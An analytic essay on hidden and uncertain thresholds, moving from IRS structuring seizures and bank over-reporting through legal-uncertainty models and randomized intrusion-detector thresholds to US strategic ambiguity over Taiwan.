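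Most of the money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations, and the pattern of transactions was the main evidence against them. TIGTA examined warrant applications and similar documents from 235 investigations, and 89% of them listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29% also listed transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid a report would be unlikely to make.

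Agents usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money, so the judges who signed the warrants had not heard the owners' explanations. In 54 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner gave a reasonable explanation. Some had kept transactions under $10,000 because of restrictions in their insurance policies. TIGTA found evidence in only 11 of those 54 cases that agents had considered the explanation.

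Other owners said that friends or bank employees had told them to keep cash deposits under $10,000. Such advice can make a harmless customer fit the pattern, and an enemy could give it on purpose. TIGTA does not describe anyone who did, but it would require neither forged documents nor access to the victim's account.

In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted intentionally keeping transactions under $10,000, which comes close to confessing to structuring. But Congress created the reporting rules to expose other crimes, and TIGTA found no sign of one in most of these cases. The 91% does not apply to everyone who structures, because the sample left out cases that the government brought mainly for something else, such as drug dealing. In the sampled cases, the government relied almost entirely on a pattern of deposits and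 mostly picked out people with lawful money.

The agencies had little reason to be more careful, because even a false alarm could bring them money. Participating state and local police could receive up to 80% of the forfeited money, and some federal prosecutors promoted what they called "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money and then negotiated a settlement. Only one of the 252 owners took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

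In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would no longer seize lawful money over structuring alone, barring exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy the following March. The number of investigations with such civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it fell to 22 in 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters telling people how to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of TIGTA's report. The IRS did not accept that it had been wrong to take the money, since the law did not require the money to have come from an illegal source.

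Since the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the IRS may seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime. Investigators therefore need evidence other than the deposit pattern. The change makes a shopkeeper who deposits legal earnings $9,900 at a time much safer from seizure, but it doesn't protect a drug dealer who does the same.

### When banks report too much

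Suspicious activity reports can also fail because banks file too many of them. A bank may be fined heavily for missing money laundering, but reporting an innocent customer takes little more than an employee's time. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that watch transactions and send reports to the government, which uses them to decide whom to investigate. If the fine for missing a case is too high, banks report transactions they barely suspect. The useful reports become harder to find, and the government can learn less even though it receives more reports.

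Suppose, for example, that a bank handles 10,000 transactions. It thinks 100 of them have a 20% chance of being money laundering, 900 have a 2% chance, and the other 9,000 have a 0.1% chance. Filing a report costs $100, so the bank will report a transaction whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine is more than $100. Investigators have time to check only 100 reports, and all reports look alike to them.

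| Fine for a missed case | Chance of laundering above which the bank reports | Reports filed | Launderers among them | Launderers found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 38 | about 4 |
| $200,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 47 | fewer than 1 |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every launderer and the government catches almost none of them. The bank knows which 100 transactions are most suspicious, but because it reports everything, the government can't tell which ones they are. The drop in launderers caught is this steep only because the example assumes that reports look alike. Real reports include a written account of the suspicion, and investigators can search them by name, so the drop should be smaller in practice.

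Takáts judged the empirical evidence consistent with the model in a 2006 draft of the article. Data from Italy are less consistent with it. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare reporting before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, particularly if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks evidently does not have to make the useful reports harder to find. But an inspector can improve a bank's evidence by showing it what it has been missing, whereas a bigger fine only lowers the bank's threshold for reporting.

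### The theory of an uncertain limit

Uncertainty about what a regulator will later count as "reason to suspect" gives real banks another reason to report too much. Many laws are vague in this way. Some require "reasonable" care, for instance, and people find out what that meant only when a court decides. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, examined how such vagueness changes behavior, and Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out the formal model. They found that uncertainty can make people either more or less cautious than the law intends.

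In the simplest version, a person chooses how much of something to do, *x*, and gets a benefit *B*(*x*). The limit might be anywhere in some range, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that it turns out to be below *x*. Anyone over the limit pays a fixed penalty *K*. The expected payoff is

*B*(*x*) − *K* · *F*(*x*).

Doing slightly more is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit is greater than *K* times the extra probability of being over the limit.

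Suppose the penalty is 100, each unit is worth *b* to the person taking it, and 13 units are available. The limit is either known to be 10 or equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12. Within that range, each extra unit raises the chance of a penalty by 25 percentage points, and so raises the expected penalty by 25.

| Units taken | *b* = 5, limit known | *b* = 5, limit uncertain | *b* = 30, limit known | *b* = 30, limit uncertain |
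|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | **40** | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | **50** | 0 | **300** | 250 |
| 12 | −40 | −40 | 260 | 260 |
| 13 | −35 | −35 | 290 | **290** |

Someone who gains 5 per unit stops at 10 when the limit is known. When the limit is uncertain, going from 8 to 9 adds 5 in benefit but 25 in expected penalties, so this person stops at 8, as a defender who hides a threshold hopes.

Someone who gains 30 per unit also stops at 10 when the limit is known, because 10 units bring 300, while taking all 13 and paying the penalty brings 290. When the limit is uncertain, the most they can safely take is 8 units, worth 240. Taking all 13 still brings 290, so they now exceed any limit the defender might have set.

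With a known limit, crossing it gains three units, so crossing is worthwhile only if 3*b* is more than 100, which means a *b* above about 33. With an uncertain limit, the choice is between 8 units and 13, so crossing gains five units and is worthwhile whenever *b* is above 20. Concealing the limit therefore makes people with a *b* below 20 take two fewer units, and makes people with a *b* between 20 and 33 take three more. People with a *b* above 33 take all 13 units either way.

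Whether hiding the limit helps the defender depends on how many people are in each group and how much harm the extra units do. A shopkeeper with a little cash to deposit has less at stake than someone laundering drug money, and is probably more easily frightened by a vague rule. If so, the cautious group is mostly people like the shopkeeper, and hiding the limit mainly restrains those the defender has least reason to fear.

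A heavier penalty can deter the others again. To deter someone who gains 30 per unit, the penalty must be above 90 if the limit is known and 150 if it is uncertain. But an innocent person who goes over the limit by mistake also pays the heavier penalty, and mistakes are more likely when nobody knows where the limit is.

Calfee and Craswell spend most of their paper on penalties that grow with the harm done. They take *L*(*x*) to be that harm, paid in full by anyone over the limit, and *x*\* to be the level of activity that is best for society as a whole. At that level, the person's incentive to do more is

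[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] · *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) · *L*(*x*\*),

where *L*′ is the harm added by one more unit and *F*′ is the added probability of being over the limit. The part before the minus sign is the temptation to do more, because the person may escape paying for the extra harm. The part after it is the reason to do less, because stepping back improves the chance of paying nothing at all. If the total is positive, people do too much. If it is negative, they hold back more than they should.

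Uncertainty about a limit gives people a reason to stay further below it only if the penalty jumps sharply at the limit. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty produces only undercompliance if violators pay just for the harm beyond the limit, so that a slight violation carries almost no penalty. A defender that responds mildly to small violations therefore makes an adversary little more cautious by hiding its threshold.

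Uncertainty also hurts people who never intend any harm. In the example, the person who gains 5 per unit ends up with 40 instead of 50. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, reach the same conclusion more generally for cases where larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement, or bring heavier sanctions. But they also find that uncertainty about the law can benefit people who act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans.

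### Evidence from tax audits and tipping points

Taxes are a natural place to look for evidence, since tax agencies rarely tell people how they choose whom to audit. The IRS keeps its formula for scoring tax returns secret. Suzanne Scotchmer and Joel Slemrod modelled a closely related uncertainty in *Randomness in Tax Enforcement* (1989), in which taxpayers do not know how much taxable income an auditor will decide they had. In their model, more randomness typically leads taxpayers to report more income, as a margin of safety. This resembles the person who retreats from 10 units to 8, but the result is theoretical.

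In *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (1992), James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee had people play a laboratory game in which they received income, decided how much of it to report, and risked an audit and a fine. The experimenters varied whether the tax rate, the fine or the chance of an audit was certain. Uncertainty made players report more income when they got nothing in return for their taxes, but less when the taxes paid for something the whole group shared. Perhaps players who were willing to contribute to a common fund became less willing when they were unsure of the rules.

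Neither study settles how people with a strong motive to cross a hidden line behave. Not knowing the chance of an audit is also different from not knowing where the limit is. Baker and Raskolnikov find that if uncertainty about detection changes only because enforcement resources vary, the change should make no difference to the people subject to the law. The players in the experiment did respond, which suggests that their choices depended on a dislike of uncertainty as well as on the expected fine. A government that hides its threshold might therefore get more caution than the calculation with *b* predicts, but it would be relying on its adversaries to dislike uncertainty too.

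*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports experiments on uncertainty about the location of a limit. Groups of ten players could contribute to a common effort, and everyone lost money if the total fell short of what was needed to avoid a catastrophe. When players knew that they needed 150 units, most groups contributed enough. When the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

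The reason is similar to the one in Calfee and Craswell's model. If a group has 149 units and needs exactly 150, one more unit prevents the whole loss. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of a hundred units, one more unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, and the player who contributes it gives up the whole unit while all ten share the benefit. Each player then does better by giving less, though the group does not.

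The danger point in these experiments is a natural one, which limits what they can show about a defender. A defender can choose a threshold to influence others and can attack an innocent party by mistake. The players also had to cooperate to stay safe, whereas a single adversary who bears the whole penalty cannot leave the effort to others. The closest parallel is a defender facing many small adversaries whose encroachments add up, each of whom can hope that the others will hold back.

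Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the width of the range, in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups usually coped with a narrow range, but cooperation broke down abruptly once the range became wide enough. In the thirteen-unit example, if the limit lies between 9 and 11 instead of 8 and 12, crossing it is worthwhile only for people who gain more than 25 per unit, up from 20. Fewer people go past the limit, but cautious people give up only one unit instead of two.

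## Attacks kept under an alarm level, and thresholds drawn at random

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the experimenters decided how widely the danger point could vary. A defender that guards a plant or a computer network with an automatic detector can decide this itself, because the threshold is a number in a program. It can keep the number fixed, change it on a timetable or have the program draw it at random. A missed attack can cause physical damage. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) gives as examples an attack on a German steel plant and the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

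Detectors for industrial plants often compare sensor measurements with the predictions of a model of the plant. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, describe a common version. The detector squares the gap between prediction and measurement and scales it by the usual amount of noise, so that the score for a single sensor averages 1 when nothing is wrong. Noise alone sometimes produces a much higher score, so the operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable. Allowing one false alarm per thousand scores requires a threshold of about 10.8.

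Suppose an attacker controls the sensor data and knows the detector's settings. The alarm sounds when a reading reaches 10, and the units of damage done in each period equal that period's reading. The attacker can hold the reading at 9.9 for 20 periods and do 198 units of damage without setting off the alarm.

The assumption that the attacker knows so much may be less pessimistic than it seems. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, argue that an attacker with enough time could learn how the plant behaves from its data and find the detector's design in leaked documents. Recent work, including *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), still assumes that the attacker knows the threshold.

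### A running total with an allowance

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is the standard cumulative test for this problem. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) traces it to a 1954 article by the statistician E. S. Page. In each period the program adds the new reading to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. In symbols, with *z* for the reading, *b* for the allowance and *S* for the total,

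*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + *z* − *b*),

and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a set level.

With an allowance of 5 and an alarm above 10, an attacker who holds readings at 9.9 adds 4.9 to the total each period. The total goes from 4.9 to 9.8 to 14.7, and the alarm sounds in the third period. To last 20 periods at a constant level, the attacker must drop to 5.5, which adds 0.5 each period and brings the total to exactly 10. The damage is then 110, instead of the 198 that 20 periods at 9.9 would cause. Spreading the damage unevenly doesn't help, because any amount above 20 allowances of 5 plus the margin of 10 sets off the alarm.

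| Test | Undetected damage in 1 period | In 20 periods | In 200 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm when one reading reaches 10 | 9.9 | 198 | 1,980 |
| Cumulative sum, allowance 5, alarm above 10 | 15 | 110 | 1,010 |
| Both tests together | 9.9 | 110 | 1,010 |

The cumulative sum is less strict about a single large attack, since its total starts at zero and can absorb a reading of 15 without setting off the alarm. A defender can fix this by running both tests. The allowance is harder to fix. An attacker who stays at or below 5 never sets off the alarm, however long the attack lasts. Against a patient attacker, the allowance is therefore the threshold that matters, and the alarm level only determines how much extra damage the attacker can do once.

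The defender should set the allowance above the average innocent reading. Murguia and Ruths prove that the total then stays bounded in normal operation. If innocent readings average 4 and the allowance is 3, the total climbs by about one unit per period and eventually causes a false alarm. An allowance that is too high hides attacks. Murguia and Ruths recommend choosing the allowance first, then setting the alarm level to get an acceptable rate of false alarms.

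Even so, the cumulative sum can be much stricter than a test of single readings. The threshold for single readings has to be about 10.8 because it must exceed the rare peaks of the noise, while the allowance only has to exceed the average, which is 1. If the operator sets the allowance at 2, the reading that an attacker can sustain falls from 10.8 to 2. In Murguia and Ruths's analysis, the lasting error that the attacker can cause in the controller's picture of the plant grows with the square root of that reading, so the error falls by more than half. This result holds only if the plant's errors fade by themselves. In an unstable plant each error feeds the next, and an attack that never sets off the alarm may make the error grow without limit.

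A cumulative test also helps someone who wants to cause a false alarm. Suppose an innocent counterpart gives readings of 4.5. To trip the single-reading test, a forger must add at least 5.5 units in one period. To trip the cumulative test, one forged unit per period is enough, because each reading is then half a unit above the allowance and the total passes 10 in the twenty-first period. The forger needs more units in all, but each one is easier to mistake for noise. The bank's daily total returns to zero every night, so small forgeries would not build up from one day to the next.

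Defenders can also test readings for something other than size. The 2020 article on the sign detector proposes checking whether they vary randomly, as real noise does, because an attacker's chosen values may not.

### Choosing the odds

In Calfee and Craswell's model, the law's vagueness determined how likely each possible limit was. A defender that draws its threshold at random can choose how likely each threshold is. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out which probabilities it should choose.

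The defender faces someone who may be an attacker or an innocent user. Innocent users behave according to a known pattern. An attacker picks an attack, gains a reward *R* from it, and loses *c* if the defender flags it. If *π* is the probability of being flagged, the attack is worth *R* − *cπ* on average.

Fixed choices are usually unstable in this game. If the defender always flags the largest attack, the attacker moves to the next largest, and the defender then has a reason to flag that one instead. The two sides can settle only when neither gains by changing its own behavior, which is called a Nash equilibrium. For the attacker to have no favorite among the attacks it uses, each must be worth the same. Comparing one attack with the next larger one gives

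*R*(larger) − *cπ*(larger) = *R*(smaller) − *cπ*(smaller),

which rearranges to

*π*(larger) − *π*(smaller) = [*R*(larger) − *R*(smaller)] / *c*.

From one attack level to the next, the probability of detection must rise by the extra reward divided by the penalty. A threshold set at a given level flags attacks at that level and above, so the defender should draw each threshold with a probability equal to the rise at that level.

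Suppose there are six possible attacks with rewards from 1 to 6, the penalty is 10, and innocent users are spread evenly over the same six levels of activity.

| Reward | Net gain if the defender flags everything above 2 | Chance of being flagged under the random rule | Average net gain under the random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −7 | 10% | 2 |
| 4 | −6 | 20% | 2 |
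| 5 | −5 | 30% | 2 |
| 6 | −4 | 40% | 2 |

Both rules hold the attacker to a net gain of 2. The fixed rule flags innocent users at four of the six levels, or 67% of them. Under the random rule, the defender draws a threshold of 3, 4, 5 or 6 with a probability of 10% each, and flags nobody the other 60% of the time. This flags 17% of innocent users on average, because it detects each larger attack only as often as needed to deter it.

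The defender can publish these odds without weakening the defense, since the attacker in the model already knows them. A concealed threshold loses its value when it leaks. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a related kind of secrecy, in which a defender tracks how often users visit a valuable server, then adds a second measure of suspicious behavior. The second measure helped the defender while the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker found out and adapted, the defender lost most, but not all, of that benefit.

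The odds depend on what an attack is worth to the attacker. An attacker who values each unit at 1.5 instead of 1 gets 3 from the attack at level 2 but an average of 9 − 4 = 5 from the attack at level 6, and so chooses the largest attack. This is the person in the earlier tables who goes past every possible limit when the limit is uncertain. The penalty also has to be large enough. With a penalty of 3 instead of 10, holding the attacker to 2 would require flagging the largest attack with a probability of 133%, which is impossible. In Dritsoula and colleagues' simulations, when attacks were worth far more than the penalty for being caught, the attacker always attacked at full strength and was always detected.

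### Who keeps the gain when the defender catches an attack

The 17% needs qualifying because the attacker's net gain of 2 is an average after penalties. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected, so someone who takes 6 under the random rule still does 6 units of damage. In the model, the defender also receives *c* for every attack it catches, to represent the future harm prevented.

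To see how much depends on that credit, suppose one user in four is an attacker and the defender loses 4.5 for each false alarm. In equilibrium, the attacker chooses levels 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probability 22.5% each and level 2 with probability 10%. Out of 100 users, each of the four upper levels has 12.5 innocent users and about 5.6 attackers. If the defender flags everyone at one of those levels, it loses 56.25 in false alarms and gains 56.25 in credit, so it has no reason to change how often it flags that level. The attacker mostly copies the innocent pattern but leaves out the less profitable part, as Dritsoula and colleagues find more generally.

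The next table shows the defender's average loss per attacker, including losses from false alarms on innocent users. There are three innocent users for each attacker.

| Rule | Damage done | Cost of false alarms | Credit for detection | Loss with credit | Loss without credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Flag everything above 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Random rule | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 6.5 |

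With the credit, the random rule is clearly the best of the three, but without the credit it is slightly worse than having no detector. It also allows more than twice as much damage as the strict fixed rule, because attackers whom the fixed rule would have limited to 2 often take 5 or 6 and accept the risk.

The credit is more realistic in some cases than in others. Dritsoula and colleagues give the example of a malicious app that an app store finds and removes. The app has already made money, but the store prevents it from making more. They point out that the model doesn't suit spam, because a filter that recognizes a message stops the spammer from gaining anything from it. It doesn't suit tax audits well either, because the fine usually depends on how much the taxpayer hid.

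Umsonst and colleagues make the opposite assumption. In their model, a detected attacker gets nothing and the defender avoids the damage. They admit that this mostly favors the defender, but argue that the operator of a system such as a power grid has to act quickly once it detects an attack. To make the attacker indifferent between attacks, the defender now has to keep the reward multiplied by the chance of escape constant. In the six-level example, holding the attacker's expected reward to 2 means letting an attack worth 3 escape two thirds of the time, one worth 4 half the time, one worth 5 two fifths of the time and one worth 6 a third of the time. This flags 35% of innocent users, about half as many as the fixed rule. The expected damage is 2 per attacker, the same as under the fixed rule, so randomizing is now better even without counting future harm.

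Their simulation of a plant with four connected water tanks has almost the same numbers. The defender can choose among six thresholds, which give one false alarm per 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 readings on average. The largest attack that each threshold misses grows in equal steps, like the rewards from 1 to 6. When the most damaging targets are also the likeliest ones, the best mix never uses the strictest threshold and draws the other five, from strict to lax, with these probabilities:

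1/3, 1/6, 1/10, 1/15, 1/3.

This gives about one false alarm per 285 readings, compared with one per 100 for a fixed threshold that holds the attacker to the same expected gain. When all four tanks are equally likely targets, the defender also drops the second-strictest threshold and uses the laxest threshold half the time.

Randomizing the threshold doesn't always help the defender. Umsonst and colleagues prove that it can be an equilibrium only if the expected damage from the largest attack that the laxest threshold misses is at least as great as the false-alarm losses avoided by using that threshold instead of the second-laxest. If attacks are too rare or too mild to meet this condition, the defender should always use the laxest threshold.

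Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, reach a more general result for decisions such as loans and university admissions, where applicants change how they present themselves to pass. They prove that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because a random rule can put all its probability on a single fixed rule. They also give conditions under which randomizing is strictly better. The best fixed rule must still make mistakes, and at least two equally good fixed rules must call for different tricks, so that an applicant has to guess which one to prepare for. Tests of different things meet this second condition more easily than two thresholds on one scale, because anyone who stays under the lower threshold also stays under the higher one.

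The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the best random rule, so it doesn't protect a defender that picks poor odds or, as in the table above, cares how large the missed attacks are. Geary and Gouk also cite Ghalme and colleagues, who found that keeping a fixed rule secret can considerably reduce its accuracy.

### One draw or a new draw at every step

The calculations so far cover a single attack. Salami tactics consist of many, so it matters how often the defender draws a threshold. Suppose an attacker plans 20 steps of the same size, and each draw has a 10% chance of producing a threshold low enough to catch a step of that size.

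If the defender draws the threshold once and keeps it, there is a 90% chance that it is too high to catch the first step, and in that case it won't catch the other 19 either. A threshold drawn once is a concealed threshold and has the same weakness against probing.

If the defender draws a new threshold at every step, an attacker's chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 12%. But an innocent user who takes the same 20 steps has the same 12% chance of avoiding a false alarm.

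| | One draw for all 20 steps | A new draw at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who complete 20 steps | 90% | 12% |
| Innocent users flagged if they make the same 20 moves | 10% | 88% |
| Innocent users flagged if they make only 2 such moves | 10% | 19% |

Redrawing the threshold therefore helps only to the extent that innocent users make suspicious moves less often than attackers do. When that is true, a cumulative sum can use the same difference without flagging anyone for a single unlucky move. A network administrator who responds to an alarm by taking a closer look may be able to tolerate a rule that eventually flags most heavy users, but a government that responds with force can't.

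Umsonst and colleagues avoid most of this problem by assuming that the defender redraws the threshold between periods and that each attack fits within one period. They suggest that this suits a factory that works in batches and can choose a new threshold for each one. Their approach also depends on the attacker, who knows the odds, being unable to tell from the plant's data which threshold is in use. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes settings in which people respond before they learn which rule was drawn from those in which they learn it first. When they learn it first, they face a known threshold each time, so uncertainty no longer deters them.

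A defender can also keep the threshold fixed and randomize when it checks. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models an intruder who moves step by step through a network towards a valuable target while the defender is inactive. The defender intervenes at random moments to disrupt this, and loses if the intruder reaches the target. The intruder knows the defender's general strategy when choosing a path, but not when the next intervention will come.

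### Thresholds that follow a timetable

Ghafouri and colleagues changed the threshold over time without randomness. They simulated one day in a city's water network, where an attack does more damage when people use more water. The attacker chooses when to start and continues until the detector catches the attack, which happens sooner if the threshold is lower.

With the best fixed threshold, the detector took six hours to detect an attack. The worst attack began in the ninth hour and did 99 units of damage, and the defender's total loss, including losses from investigating false alarms, was 181.86. The best timetable made the detector very lax when demand was low and much stricter from about midday. The worst attack then did only 39 units of damage, and the total loss fell about 24% to 138.88, even after including the loss from changing the settings.

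The improvement in this simulation comes from accepting more false alarms when an attack would do the most harm, which is the rule from Nesse's lion example applied hour by hour. Surprise plays no part, because the attacker knows the whole timetable. The size of the benefit depends on how much the stakes vary and on the penalty for each change of threshold, which was 10 in this example. With a penalty of 45 or more, the best timetable kept the threshold fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues left randomized thresholds to future work.

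### Moving the rest of the system

Engineers call any deliberate, repeated change of this sort a moving target defense. Some versions change features of the protected system itself, such as its network addresses or the impedance of its power lines, which can confuse an attacker. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes a trade-off between leaving the system exposed too long and harming its service by changing it too often.

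*BALLAST* (2026) measured the harm from changing network settings in an industrial system that doses chemicals. With fixed settings, the system lost no data packets and its acidity stayed within limits. When a defense changed the settings every 60 seconds without checking the state of the plant, the system lost 12.3% of its packets and broke the acidity limits 16 times. The article's own method, which takes the physical process into account, cut the loss to 0.08% with no violations. Randomizing only the detector's threshold avoids this problem, as Umsonst and colleagues point out, because the detector sits outside the loop that controls the plant. The only drawbacks are false alarms and the work of switching thresholds.

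If the detector is a neural network, it may have no single threshold to move. Attackers can learn how a fixed network decides by testing it repeatedly, so *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) replaces it with a pool of networks, combines their decisions and updates the pool periodically to make what attackers have learned out of date. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) warns, however, that an attacker with partial or delayed knowledge of a power grid's settings could study them over many changes and develop better attacks. A defender that randomizes using equilibrium odds is less vulnerable to this, because it chose those odds on the assumption that the attacker knows them.

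### When the attacker can change the evidence enough

No choice of odds can make up for evidence that the attacker can rewrite. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, study an attacker who uses both exploits at once, making hostile data look innocent and innocent data look hostile. The attacker can distort each kind only up to a limit, and the defender may randomize its decisions. They give the example of computer networks, where some attackers hide malicious traffic while others send fake traffic to overwhelm the detector with alarms.

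A defender that collects more data usually raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks. Tondi and colleagues identify the cases in which even a randomized rule can't make both error rates shrink quickly towards zero. In these cases, the permitted distortion is large enough to close the gap between innocent and hostile data. In the opening example, innocent counterparts showed 5 units of evidence on average and hostile ones 12. If an attacker can hide 4 units of hostile evidence and add 3 units to an innocent party, both averages become 8. A random threshold changes how often the defender flags each party, but doesn't help it tell them apart.

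In this model, the attacker's best strategy is the same whatever rule the defender uses, so the attacker doesn't need to discover the threshold and the defender gains nothing by hiding it. The defender could still do better by making the evidence harder to distort.

*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that every detector misses some attacks because they are too faint, so it tunes the detector to limit the damage those attacks can do rather than to catch as many attacks as possible. The 2026 article on sensor-fusion systems assumes the attacker knows the plant, its controller and the alarm threshold, and bases its defense on a set of secure sensors. As with Carlson's radar test over the Persian Gulf, the defender gets better evidence and doesn't have to rely on a secret threshold.

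## Pressure on Taiwan and a line the United States does not state

A government can see that an adversary has crossed a line and still decide not to act, unlike a program that guards a plant, which does whatever its threshold requires. The United States does not say whether it would fight if China attacked Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims. Officials and scholars call this policy strategic ambiguity.

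### What Washington leaves unsaid

A 1954 treaty obliged the United States to help defend Taiwan. Washington recognized the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended the treaty a year later. Congress replaced it with the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the sale of defensive arms to Taiwan and requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island (Hass, Blanchette and colleagues 2026, *Cross-Strait crossroads*, notes). The act does not commit the United States to using that capacity.

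In *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, Turpin (2026) describes the policy as a Cold War compromise. Washington wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, peace in the strait, and unofficial ties with Taiwan. Vagueness carried little risk because China could not get an army across the water.

In the mid-1990s Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, then at the Pentagon, what the United States would do in a crisis. According to Small Wars Journal, he answered that Americans did not know, because it would depend on the circumstances, and that the Chinese did not know either. If Nye was right, a president would decide during the crisis, as a naval captain does under the rules of engagement, and could not say in advance what the decision would be. Washington would then have no fixed threshold to hide.

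### One doubt for two audiences

The United States wants to deter China from attacking Taiwan and to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, which would probably provoke an attack. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* calls this dual deterrence and treats ambiguity as a separate matter.

A simple calculation shows how one doubt can serve both aims. Let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of Beijing and Taipei, that the United States would fight. Suppose Beijing would gain *G* by taking Taiwan unopposed and lose *L* if the Americans intervened. It holds back when

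*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose Taipei would gain *D* from declaring independence under American protection and lose *M* without it. It holds back when

*p* < *M* / (*D* + *M*).

If *G* is 30 and *L* is 70, Beijing is restrained if it believes the chance is above 30%. If *D* is 20 and *M* is 80, Taipei is restrained if it believes the chance is below 80%. Any belief between 30% and 80% restrains both, so Washington can be vague.

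The range of beliefs that restrains both sides narrows as China's forces improve. If Beijing would lose only 20 in a war with the United States, the chance of American help for Taiwan must be above 60% to deter it. If the loss falls to 5, the chance must be above 86%, and no single belief restrains both sides. Washington would then need Beijing and Taipei to expect that it would very probably help if China attacked unprovoked, but would be much less likely to help if Taipei declared independence first.

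### The case for a stated commitment

In September 2020, Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed roughly this kind of promise in *American Support for Taiwan Must Be Unambiguous*. They wanted the United States to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan.

Sacks restated the case in February 2026, in the Jackson School of International Studies' *David Sacks Interview* (2026). He thinks China held back for decades mainly because it could not have taken Taiwan, so the long peace is little evidence that ambiguity works. China is now much stronger and, in his view, more willing to take risks. He fears that Xi Jinping will one day have a credible military option and convince himself that the Americans would stay out. Turpin adds that authoritarian governments tend to think democracies are unwilling to fight, and that a vague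 policy encourages them.

The usual objection is that a promise would embolden Taipei. Sacks replies that the promise would depend on Taiwan's not declaring independence, and that Taiwanese voters, who mostly prefer the status quo, know that a declaration could mean war whatever Washington has said. This seems right about a formal declaration, but it helps less with smaller moves, such as a speech or a foreign visit, which Beijing may call a provocation even if Taipei does not. Someone would have to judge which of these moves broke the condition.

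Defenders of ambiguity also worry about the effects of promising to defend Taiwan. The American Conservative's *‘Strategic Clarity’ on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* objects that the promise would add another major security commitment. Chang-Liao and Fang (2021) describe a dilemma in which a strong commitment could drag the United States into an unwanted war, while a weak one could make an invasion more attractive. A promise deters only to the extent that it changes Beijing's estimate of *p*. If Chinese planners already assume that the Americans will come, Washington would give up its freedom of choice for very little added deterrence.

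Hass and colleagues, reporting on a series of expert workshops, conclude that the two camps disagree mainly about how Beijing reads American signals, and that the debate will not be resolved without better evidence on that point. A smaller group wants the opposite kind of clarity. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* proposes ruling out direct American intervention and looking for other ways to deter China. In the calculation above, this sets *p* at zero, so deterrence would depend entirely on Taiwan's own defenses and the other penalties for an attack.

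### What American leaders said in 2026

President Joe Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time his staff said that the policy had not changed. Donald Trump has been vaguer. When Xi asked him directly at their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump replied, "I don't talk about that," according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*.

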